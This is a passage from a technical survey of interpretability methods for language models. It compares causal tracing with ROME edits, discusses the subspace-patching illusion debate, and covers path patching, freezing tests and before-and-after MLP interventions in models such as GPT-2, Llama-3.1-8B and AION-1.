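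ROME's formula uses the old output $Wk_*$ only to subtract it, so the edited layer will write $v_*$ whether its old output encoded the true fact, some other property of the subject or nothing relevant. Although ROME changes weights, its effect on the edited prompt is close to that of a patch, because it replaces what the MLP writes at one position. A successful edit shows that later layers can use $v_*$, but not that the edited layer used to supply the old fact.

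### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs around a layer, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and then used ROME to insert a false fact at that layer. Their main measure of the edit's success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the false object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

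At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and it was close to zero in most other layers. It should have been positive if tracing finds the best place to edit. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well away from the layers that editing methods usually change, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and together they explained 94.8%.

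ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, layer 28, which left little variation between facts for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failure at that layer. Other editing methods and objectives left more variation to predict. Hase and colleagues tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer that the model gives to a noisy subject, and making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. The last of these is as close as an edit can come to causal tracing. Across these four objectives and several editing methods, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The near-zero relationship also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset and with zero ablation in place of tracing.

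The failure at the last layer fits the model's structure. ROME writes the new fact at the last subject token, and only attention can carry it from there to the position that makes the prediction. No attention remains after layer 28, but three more layers of it follow layer 25, where editing still works. An edit thus seems to need to be somewhere on the signal's path to the answer, and many layers are on that path.

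### What the mismatch means

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where representations carry factual information, while editing finds where an intervention best changes the model's output. They add that an edit in one layer could override the contributions of earlier or later layers. They summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because a transformer's layers are not interchangeable.

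This seems less surprising when a layer's output is viewed as a vector added to the residual stream. The optimiser only has to find an output for layer 25 that the remaining layers turn into the new answer. It searches for a different $v_*$ at each layer, so the edit doesn't have to make layer 25 behave like layer 6.

A third reading is that the traced layers transmit the fact. A state that carries "Seattle" has a high tracing effect whichever component put it there, and an MLP that amplifies "Seattle" can have one too. On this reading, the mismatch is unsurprising because neither method measures storage. Hase and colleagues write of successful edits at layers where a fact "is not actually stored", but they infer where it is stored from the trace. Their results show that tracing effects don't predict edit success. This removes the support that editing seemed to give the storage claim, but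 doesn't show that the claim is false. The severed-MLP test still supports some role for the MLPs in recall.

Researchers continued to use traces to choose which layers to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a synthetic study of knowledge editing, traced a two-layer model at the last subject token, found a larger effect for the first MLP than for the second, and edited the first. If a prompt continues after the subject, the second MLP at that token can't affect the answer, because no attention layer follows it to carry its output to later tokens. The trace would then show a larger effect for the first MLP regardless of where the model stored the fact.

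### A direction inside an MLP that carries nothing

A problem with subspace patching led to a more detailed explanation of why edits work in so many layers. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe an MLP that a feature bypasses through the skip connection. Patching the MLP's whole activation has almost no effect, yet patching one direction inside it changes the model's answer as if the MLP carried the feature.

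Let $h$ be the MLP's hidden activation and $W_{\text{out}}$ the matrix that turns it into the MLP's output. In GPT-2 small, $h$ has 3,072 entries and the output only 768, so $W_{\text{out}}$ sends at least 2,304 dimensions of $h$ to zero. Let $n$ be a unit vector with $W_{\text{out}}n=0$, and suppose the donor and receiver activations differ by $\delta$ along $n$. Let $m$ be a unit vector at right angles to $n$ along which the two activations are equal. The model could use $W_{\text{out}}m$ if the MLP wrote it, but the MLP normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues call $n$ causally disconnected and $m$ dormant.

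Now patch along $v=(n+m)/\sqrt2$. The donor and receiver differ by $\delta/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the receiver's activation becomes

$$\tilde h = h+\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\,v = h+\frac{\delta}{2}(n+m),\qquad W_{\text{out}}\tilde h = W_{\text{out}}h+\frac{\delta}{2}\,W_{\text{out}}m.$$

The difference between the donor and receiver along $n$ sets the size of the patch, and the patch's component along $m$ changes the output. Patching along either direction alone has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on $n$ and the donor and receiver have the same value along $m$.

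For a two-dimensional example, suppose the donor's activation is $(1,0)$, the receiver's is $(-1,0)$, and the MLP adds three times the second coordinate to a logit difference.

| Patch | Activation afterwards | MLP's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(-1,0)$ | 0 |
| First coordinate | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| Second coordinate | $(-1,0)$ | 0 |
| Both coordinates | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| Along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,1)$ | 3 |

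The diagonal patch produces an activation that neither input produces, so an MLP that scores highly may have neither computed nor transmitted the feature.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one in which John gives a book to Mary. S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second, and Name Movers in layers 9 to 11 read it. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. To look for the signal, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer in the desired way. The score is the percentage by which the patch reduces the original logit difference between the names. At 100%, the average difference is zero, and above 100% it favors the wrong name.

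| Patch at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

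When the disconnected part was removed from each direction, the one in the MLP lost most of its effect, while the one in the stream kept nearly all of its effect. These scores come from sentences with names and templates not used in the training, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain them. The most informative control replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. DAS then found a direction with an even stronger effect, although a random MLP can't have learned anything about names.

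### The same trick with facts

The effect was larger for facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, so that patching an MLP along it at the last subject token would make the model place one landmark in another's city. Patching along these directions changed the answer in many layers, but not when the disconnected part was removed. Patching the whole MLP barely changed the logits. This small change doesn't contradict the 6.6 points from causal tracing, because tracing usually restores several adjacent MLPs together, according to Hase and colleagues.

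From any such patch one can build a rank-one edit. Suppose the patch changes the receiver's activation by $c\,v$. Choose any vector $b$ with $b^{\top}h=1$, and add $c\,W_{\text{out}}v\,b^{\top}$ to the weights. The edited matrix gives

$$\big(W_{\text{out}}+c\,W_{\text{out}}v\,b^{\top}\big)h=W_{\text{out}}(h+c\,v),$$

which is the same output as the patch. Unlike the patch, the edit applies at every token, but when Makelov and colleagues chose $b$ to disturb other activations as little as possible, the difference in the model's predictions was negligible.

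They also did the reverse, approximating ROME edits with interventions on a single direction, this time allowing the direction to have any length. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

This explains how the result of Hase and colleagues could arise. An edit needs an MLP whose activations identify the subject and whose output can write a vector that favours the new object. An MLP on the route can meet both conditions without holding the old fact, so a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored it. Makelov and colleagues object to that inference but not to the edits themselves, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

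### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as part of how a network actually represents information across many neurons. The inputs and earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and these can include directions that don't affect later layers. A faithful direction can therefore have a disconnected part.

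Wu and colleagues' main example is a small network from the original paper by Makelov and colleagues. Its three hidden units have values $(x,0,x)$, and it outputs twice the second plus the third, so it returns $x$ through the third unit. Patching that unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also gives 5 but leaves the third unit unchanged. Makelov and colleagues count only the third unit as faithful. Wu and colleagues apply the test for an illusion to that unit's direction, $(0,0,1)$, which splits into $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which the output ignores, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with the second vector alone gives only 1.8, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

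That number depends on using the second vector at its reduced length. Patching the subspace it spans requires rescaling it to unit length, which gives 5 again, so the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the gap larger, but it makes the gap smaller. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output has only one direction that matters. The example therefore can't settle the argument either way. An MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have this problem.

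Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They also argue that roughly halving the logit difference can mean very little, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer this second objection in their paper by pointing out that GPT-2 small usually favours the right name by a factor of about 33. They add that several components tend to share a signal, and that three components with this much influence would together change the prediction.

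Wu and colleagues object that, for facts, a direction trained on a single pair only has to make the model return the donor's answer, and many directions can do that without representing anything of interest. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. This is a good criticism of using the directions as explanations, but it doesn't affect the link to editing, because ROME also optimises for one fact at a time.

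They also repeated the search in GPT-2 small at several sites around each block, and scored each site by the share of patches that gave the answer predicted by a simple algorithm. At the last token, a direction in the stream entering layer 8 scored about 11%, one in the attention output about 48%, and one in the stream leaving the layer about 69%. The MLP's input and output scored zero. Single earlier tokens scored close to zero, and all of them together at layer 7 reached only 3%. Comparing sites before and after the attention block, and checking earlier tokens, comes closer to showing where a feature is computed than any single site's score. The results suggest that the attention heads computed the name's position instead of copying it. But DAS looks for a direction that changes the answer when patched, so it could miss a readable upstream signal that one direction doesn't capture.

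The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, became a co-author of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* in the version published in 2024. That version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Both sides also find the position signal in the stream after layer 8.

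The remaining question is partly how to describe the MLP. One could call it inactive, or say that it contains two directions, $(n+m)/\sqrt2$ and $(n-m)/\sqrt2$, whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that the second description is possible, but think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in every MLP along a route. The result with random weights supports their view. Under either description, the MLP as a whole makes little difference to the answer, and the patch gives it an effect that it doesn't have in a normal run.

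### How the training objective inflates an effect

In GPT-2 small, even the direction that both sides accept removes more of the logit difference (140.7%) than the whole stream that contains it (123.6%). In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study this pattern in general. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS has a median score two to three times that of patching the whole state.

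Their explanation starts from a linear approximation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the donor's and the receiver's state, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to that state. Patching the whole state changes the output by about $w\cdot\Delta$. If we split $\Delta$ into orthogonal parts, their effects add up to this total. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

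For one pair of inputs, the largest possible effect of a single direction follows from a short calculation. Patching along a unit vector $d$ has the effect $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, this is largest when $d$ lies halfway between them:

$$\max_d\,(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)=\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\,\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2},\qquad w\cdot\Delta=\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta.$$

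When $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way, the best direction has the same effect as the whole state. When $\cos\theta=0.2$, it has three times that effect. At a right angle, the whole state has no effect, but the best direction still has an effect of $\frac{1}{2}\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|$. In the two-dimensional example, where $w=(0,3)$ and $\Delta=(2,0)$, this effect is 3. The illusion is therefore the extreme case of a more general pattern, in which the best direction has a larger effect than the whole state.

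DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the donor's answer becomes more likely, so training favors directions near this maximum. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the explanation just before the output, in the last block's state at the last position, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On film reviews, a direction trained with cross-entropy had 3.0 times that effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and between 2.0 and 4.8 times across six small models. Across fourteen models, changing only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the input, brought the direction's effect close to that target.

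Inside the network, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most sites, including some where whole-state patching had no significant effect. The excess came mostly through changes in attention. Here too, an objective that targeted the effect of the whole state removed most of the excess. This is direct evidence that the size of a learned effect depends on the training objective as well as the network. The additive argument is only a first-order approximation and can fail when a patch changes the state a lot.

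Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend whole-state patching as the baseline for learned interventions because it involves no training and transfers only what the network produced at the site. Comparing against it guards against effects created by training the intervention, but a learned intervention that matches the baseline could still be acting on a signal that was only passing through the residual stream.

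## Tests that intervene at two places

Intervening on the output of the layer-20 MLP can't show how the MLP produced that output, but intervening on its input can help. In several tests based on this idea, researchers intervene on a component and on something upstream or downstream of it, then compare the results. These tests can distinguish computing a feature from transmitting it when intervening at one place can't, but each relies on an assumption about routes or variables that may be false.

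### Changing one route

Patching a component A normally changes what every later component reads. Path patching changes what only one of them, B, reads. Let $x_B$ be B's normal input in the receiver run, $c_A$ the output of A in that run, and $c_A'$ the output of A in the donor run. The researcher gives B the input

$$\tilde x_B = x_B - c_A + c_A',$$

while every other component still reads the original stream. B then writes something new, and the components after B respond to it. To test the route from A straight to the logits, the researcher adds $c_A'-c_A$ to the final stream and keeps every other component's output as it was.

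Path patching can distinguish what Heimersheim and Nanda call mediation and amplification. In mediation, A affects the answer only through B. In amplification, A also affects the answer directly, and B boosts A's signal. Suppose A writes 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the mediation case, A's output adds nothing to the logit directly, but B reads it and adds 4. In the amplification case, A's output adds 1 directly and B adds another 3. The table gives the rise in the logit after patching clean activations into the corrupted run.

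| | Patch A | Patch B | Only the route from A to B | Only the route from A to the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Amplification | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Ordinary patching restores all or most of the answer in every case. B scores lower under amplification, but a lower score isn't a reliable sign of amplification, because B would also score 3 if it were one of two relays and the other carried the remaining 1. The last column distinguishes amplification from the other cases, since only then does A have a direct effect.

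Under amplification, the signal for the answer was already in the stream in the form that the unembedding reads, so B transmitted it. Under mediation, the table would be the same whether B copied a finished answer from A or computed the answer from something else that A sent.

Path patching also misses any route that the researcher doesn't test. A may also reach B through a third component C, and changing only the direct route from A to B leaves the route through C unchanged. The direction of patching affects how many routes appear. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, restoring two clean routes, which is called denoising, is enough to bring back "Prize". One route runs from "Nobel" to the head that copies it, and the other from "Peace" to the neuron that combines the two words. If the researcher instead corrupts every route that isn't needed, three must stay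 clean, because the neuron also depends on the route from the head. Denoising finds only a cross-section of the circuit, so a researcher who takes it for the whole circuit will leave out a step.

### What a route carries

Finding out what component B receives requires donors that each differ from the receiver in only one property. Darade and Thorat did this in their digit-extraction models, where the answer depends on a number, a base and a digit position. They replaced only the keys and values (the content that attention fetches) that the answer positions read from the digit-position token, and left that token's own stream unchanged. This patch transferred the donor's digit position but never its number or base, even though a probe could read the quotient at that token.

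Omitted routes are less of a concern here than usual because the model attends only to earlier positions, and $D$ comes last before the answer in the test prompts. The patched attention is therefore the only route from the $D$ token to the first digit of the answer. No earlier position has access to $D$, so the model must combine $D$ with $N$ at the answer positions. A parallel copy of the quotient could still hide some use of it. If the answer positions also calculated the quotient and used their own version whenever the two disagreed, the patch would give the same result.

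The timing is also evidence against the answer positions relying on the quotient. The quotient was most readable at the token for $D$ after layer 2, counting from 0. Blocking attention from the answer positions to this token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Blocking layers 2 to 9 lowered it to 91.04%, and adding layer 1 lowered it to 35.06%. So the answer positions depend most on what they read in early layers. Blocking attention can put a model in a state it never normally reaches, so Darade and Thorat also patched layer 1 alone with a donor that had a different $D$. The three trained models then gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases on average, with a range of 43% to 81%.

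Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task. They kept about a fifth of the candidates, which preserved 93.40% accuracy. $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly reached the answer positions separately. How the answer positions combine them is still unknown, and Darade and Thorat don't claim that the model never uses the formula.

The title *Represented Is Not Computed* uses "computed" to mean "causally used in forming the answer". In this report's sense of the word, the model may well compute the quotient at the token for $D$. The probes explained up to 96% of the quotient's variance, while a linear regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained only half, so the model makes the quotient easier to read at that token.

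### Holding suspected relays at their normal values

A freezing test starts from an ablation that has an effect and asks which later components pass that effect on. The researcher ablates A again, but this time holds a set of suspected relays $F$ at the outputs they had in the normal run. If $E$ is the effect of the plain ablation and $E_F$ the effect with the relays frozen, the share that passed through them is

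$$1-\frac{E_F}{E}.$$

Guo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the late blocks of GPT-2 small.

Freezing a relay and cutting the route into it can give opposite results. Suppose A sends its signal to two relays, R1 and R2, and ablating A lowers the logit by 4. The table shows how much the logit drops in each test of R1.

| What the answer needs | Cut the route from A to R1 | Ablate A but freeze R1 |
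|---|---|---|
| Either relay | 0 | 0 |
| Both relays | 4 | 4 |

When either relay alone is enough, cutting the route makes R1 appear to do nothing, while freezing makes it appear to carry the whole effect. When the answer needs both relays, the conclusions are reversed. Both tests are therefore worth running, and a small share in both is better evidence against a relay than a small share in one.

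Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, ran both. AION-1 is a transformer trained on astronomical observations. They used its activations to predict redshift, the shift of a galaxy's light towards longer wavelengths, which indicates its distance. Predictions from a few brightness measurements had an $R^2$ of 0.869, and adding images raised it to 0.931. Much of the gain depends on Head 3, an attention head in the first of twelve blocks. Setting its output to zero lowered $R^2$ by 0.052, while doing the same to any other head in the block lowered it by at most 0.003. For the dustiest fifth of galaxies, zeroing Head 3 lowered $R^2$ by 0.108. Replacing the outputs of the other eleven heads in the block with their averages still gave an $R^2$ of 0.928.

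These scores don't show whether Head 3 performs the decisive computation or only starts one that later heads carry out. Zhang and colleagues screened all 144 heads and found four in later blocks with a measurable effect on the dustiest galaxies. Cutting the route from Head 3 to any one of them accounted for at most 7% of Head 3's effect, compared with at most 0.2% for control heads. They then ablated Head 3 while holding all four at their normal outputs. Holding them fixed removed only 3% of Head 3's effect in the dustiest galaxies, about as much as holding four control heads fixed.

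Neither row of the table fits these numbers, so none of the four heads is a major relay. But this doesn't show that the computation happens in Head 3, because the tests left out the MLPs, the direct route through the stream, and combinations of many weak routes. Later components may also do part of the computation. When Zhang and colleagues gave a linear probe the activations from the brightness measurements together with Head 3's average output, it closed only 5% of the gap in redshift prediction that images normally close. They also tested four families of operations that an astronomer might expect, such as correcting colours for dust in the Milky Way, and none explained the head's output. Head 3 might carry brightness values to the image positions for the block's own MLP to combine, but nobody has tested that.

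The percentages depend on how one ablates Head 3. Replacing its output with an average lowered $R^2$ by 0.099, nearly twice as much as replacing it with zero. Freezing also creates a state that no normal run produces, in which Head 3 is missing but the four later heads keep the outputs they had when it was present.

The same model shows how parallel copies of a feature can make a test fail. Head 1 in the first block gives the best readout of how spread out a galaxy is, with an $R^2$ of 0.767, but ablating it changed the redshift $R^2$ by less than 0.002 in every group of galaxies. The model does use this property, since replacing the images with compact or blurred versions of the same brightness badly damaged its predictions. Ablating Head 1 has little effect because the other eleven heads together still give a readout with an $R^2$ of 0.771.

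Zhang and colleagues then erased the direction that carries this property from the whole output of the first block. The score of a linear probe on the average activation fell from 0.903 to zero there, but recovered to 0.909 right after the attention in block 2. This makes that attention look as if it computes the property, because it makes the property readable again. In a normal run, the property is already readable when it reaches block 2, so a test that damages the input can give a component a role it doesn't normally have. Zhang and colleagues applied the erasure at every position, but it guarantees only that a linear probe can't read the property from the average over positions, so individual positions may still have held it.

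### Before and after one MLP

Another approach is to intervene just before and just after a component and compare which variables each intervention can control. If the component computes the answer from two inputs, intervening before it should control each input separately, and intervening after it should control only the result. If the component copies a finished answer, changing one input just before it should have no effect.

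The two small networks check whether both inputs are 1. MLP 2 copies the result in Network 1 and computes it in Network 2. If the input is $(1,0)$ and we change only $b$ to 1 in the stream just before MLP 2, Network 1 still gives a logit of 0, because MLP 1 has already computed that the inputs aren't both 1. Network 2 gives 4, because MLP 2 reads the new $b$. If we change $b$ just after MLP 2, both networks give 0.

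Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used this test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain additions such as "6+8=". They first patched the whole residual stream, and for weekdays the donor's answer appeared at the last token from about layer 18. That didn't show whether the model had computed the answer there or copied it from another position.

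In another whole-stream patch, the donor prompt was about two days after Monday and the receiver prompt about five days after Thursday. Patching the last token at layer 15 made the model answer "Saturday", two days after Thursday. Such hybrid answers occurred in 81% of cases. At that layer, the last token holds the number of days but not yet the weekday. Information there can't flow back to earlier positions, so the model must combine the two at the last token after layer 15. Whole-stream patching couldn't locate this step more precisely, because by the time the weekday arrives, the number is already at the same position and any patch moves both.

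Feucht and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search to find separate subspaces for the starting month, the offset (the number of months to add) and the resulting month. They searched the stream at the last token before and after every MLP, and did the same for the other tasks. The subspaces had at most 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. For example, patching the starting-month subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", two months after October. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer on held-out pairs of prompts, before and after the MLP in layer 18.

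| Task | Starting value, before | Offset, before | Result, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Feucht and colleagues summarise the scores before the MLP as over 95% for months, weekdays and hours, though two of the scores are slightly lower. Immediately after the MLP, the score for the starting month was about 80 points lower, while the resulting month had become controllable.

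Feucht and colleagues describe the inputs as "consumed", but the earlier vector for "August" is still in the stream unless the MLP cancels it. The fall most likely occurs because later layers now use the result instead. The comparison therefore identifies the MLP as the last component that needs the two inputs separately.

The evidence is weaker for plain addition, where the inputs were only moderately separable before the MLP. Probes could also detect periodic features of the sum from around layer 15. In that task, the model may do some of the adding in earlier layers, or it may represent the two numbers jointly.

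### What the test needs

The before-and-after test works for an MLP because an MLP reads only its own position, so everything it can use is at the site before it. The test doesn't work the same way for attention, which also reads earlier positions. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, patching the stream at a closing bracket recovered nothing just before layer 1's attention and everything just after it. Blocking the connection from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. The attention head fetched the opening bracket, whose identity was already readable at its own position. The same jump in recovery would appear if an earlier position had computed the answer and the head had only copied it.

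The test also depends on choosing the right variable. Feucht and colleagues searched for the resulting month after the MLP and found a subspace that transferred it. Yet the MLP seems to write the sum instead. When they patched from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14 (8 + 6), or sometimes 114, and never a month. Those two answers made up over 60% of the results. Patching from prompts with the same resulting month but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. In reverse, patching from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February". Even where the model got the month wrong, patching still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

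So the MLP computes the sum, and later layers convert 14 into February. The search for "the resulting month" succeeded because the sum determines the month, so changing the sum also changes the month. A high score for a variable therefore doesn't show that the model has already computed that variable. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the later layers convert the sum into a month.

Weekdays were harder, because it isn't obvious which number represents Monday in the model. Patching between additions and weekdays gave sensible results only after Feucht and colleagues set Monday to 5. But when they pushed the activations towards chosen sums in a different experiment, setting Saturday to 0 worked best, which would make Monday 2. They acknowledge they don't understand the numbering.

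Learning a subspace carries another risk, because the search can find a direction that changes the answer without carrying the signal in normal runs, as in the subspace-patching illusion. This is somewhat less of a concern here because the same search, with the same training, couldn't find a good subspace for the starting month after the MLP, so it doesn't succeed everywhere. The transfers between tasks also help, because Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on only one task. The experiment that pushed activations towards chosen sums is weaker evidence about normal runs, because it had to make the relevant signals ten times their usual size.

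### The 28 neurons

The test shows that the MLP in layer 18 combines the inputs, but not how. To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the subspace for the result. If $d_i$ is that vector and $R$ has the subspace's directions as columns, the overlap is $\|R^{\top}d_i\|/\|d_i\|$. With a threshold of 0.4, which they chose by eye, they found 28 neurons for plain addition, about 0.2% of the layer. The neurons they found for the other tasks were all among these 28, except one for hours. They then measured accuracy after setting these neurons to zero, and again after setting only the MLP's other neurons to zero. For months, weekdays and hours, the table covers offsets of up to one full cycle.

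| Task | Normal | 28 neurons zeroed | Only the 28 kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

By themselves, these ablations could also be explained by neurons that only copy a sum. Together with the before-and-after test, they suggest that a small part of the MLP does most of the MLP's addition. The model remains well above chance without the 28 neurons, so other neurons or layers must contribute. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues missed probably include some for large numbers, since most errors with only the 28 kept occurred when both numbers were large.

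Each neuron responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period write to the same plane in the residual stream, where their outputs add up to an arrow whose angle represents the sum modulo that period. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, so the arrows for periods 5, 10 and 20 all point to 2, and the arrow for period 2 points to 0. These periods suit base 10, and the model doesn't use a period of 12 for months or 7 for weekdays at this stage.

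Llama's MLPs can combine inputs by multiplying them. A neuron writes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)\,d_i,$$

where $h$ is the stream after normalisation, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are learned vectors that read from it, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. About 17 of the 28 neurons use one factor mainly for the starting value and the other mainly for the offset. In one of them, the first factor responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on.

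Multiplication is useful here because of the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two inputs, finding the angle of their sum requires multiplying what the stream holds for one by what it holds for the other, which a linear reader can't do. In the simplest case, period 2, the sum is even if both inputs are even or both are odd. This is the same problem as deciding whether two pairs of shapes agree, which no linear reader could solve. Adding two numbers at one position was a hard case for the usability definition, but the MLP counts as computing these periodic features under both definitions.

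Two neurons handle the even-odd distinction. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two to zero, the model shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. These results come from one model and questions that involve adding, so other models may work differently.

### Transplanting a message and restoring the reader

The tests described so far identify components' roles in models where those roles are not independently known. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* calibrates its test on networks whose design determines which components compute. It concerns global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which specialised processes share information by broadcasting it. Its main model is a small language model with 6.9 million parameters and four recurrent modules, rather than a transformer. The modules can exchange information only through a shared channel, the workspace.

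One module, the source, stores who holds each object, and another, the receiver, stores where each person is. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. Both inputs include the question of where the football is. The test runs the model on the original input but replaces the source's message with the one from the donor run. If the message doesn't affect the receiver, the answer stays "room". If the message contains the answer and the receiver only relays it, the answer becomes "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the receiver retrieves the location it has stored for him, the answer becomes "hospital".

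In two of the calibration networks, the receiver's only input was the source's message, so the source had to compute the answer. In two others, the source sent the person's name and the receiver looked up the place. The test classified all 1,024 cases correctly for each network. Two further models, trained counterparts of Networks 1 and 2, had the same architecture and differed only in their training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly and failed without the workspace, and an ordinary patch moved both to the donor's answer every time. In a test with three possible answers, one model relayed the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the combined answer in all 512.

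The four main models gave the combined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases after the transplant, compared with 0.4% before it. The receiver therefore computes the answer, but the message could affect it either by changing the receiver's queries, which select a record from its memory, or by changing the receiver's internal state directly. A second intervention separates these possibilities because it sets the message and the queries independently. The table shows how often each combination produced the combined answer.

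| | Queries from the normal run | Queries from the transplant run |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| Transplanted message | 0.4% | 97.2% |

The transplanted message affects the output only through the queries. Restoring the normal queries while leaving the transplanted message in place brought back the complete original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing the transplant's queries with the original message reproduced the transplant's output, also in 2,047 cases. The transplant had changed the output in 2,015 cases, and both results held in 2,013 of those. Random changes of the same size to the queries left 93% to 97% of the transplant's effect in place, so disturbing the queries doesn't by itself explain the result.

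The message thus works as a pointer, much as in the lookback mechanism of Prakash and colleagues. The test doesn't show how the source determined that Bill has the football, and it requires inputs for which the three accounts predict different answers. Restoring the queries also creates a mismatch that never occurs normally, because the message refers to Bill while the receiver looks up Jeff. The mismatch seems harmless in this model, since the original output came back almost every time.

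The main model has no route around the workspace, which is rarely true of a transformer. The same study also trained two models with a second channel to test the effect of a parallel route. The transplant showed that both models still use the workspace, moving 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer. Zeroing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, so that test alone would suggest that the workspace hardly matters. The transplant counts, however, don't measure how much of the normal computation goes through the workspace.

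Another check used a pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which generates a name and later looks it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the internal representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The queries have no exact counterpart here that can be swapped as neatly, so the test changed the attention weights from the answer position in the layers where that position reads the table. Restoring and installing these weights both worked in 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant had changed, compared with 2 of 72 for random weights. In the other 56 cases the transplant changed nothing, perhaps because the model could still get the original name from elsewhere.

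## Evidence from weights and from maps between layers

Overwriting an activation does not change the weights that produced it, so networks that produce the same activation in different ways can give the same result. Other methods examine how the activation arises, either by copying or decomposing a component's weights or by comparing the residual stream before and after the component.

### Copying weights between models

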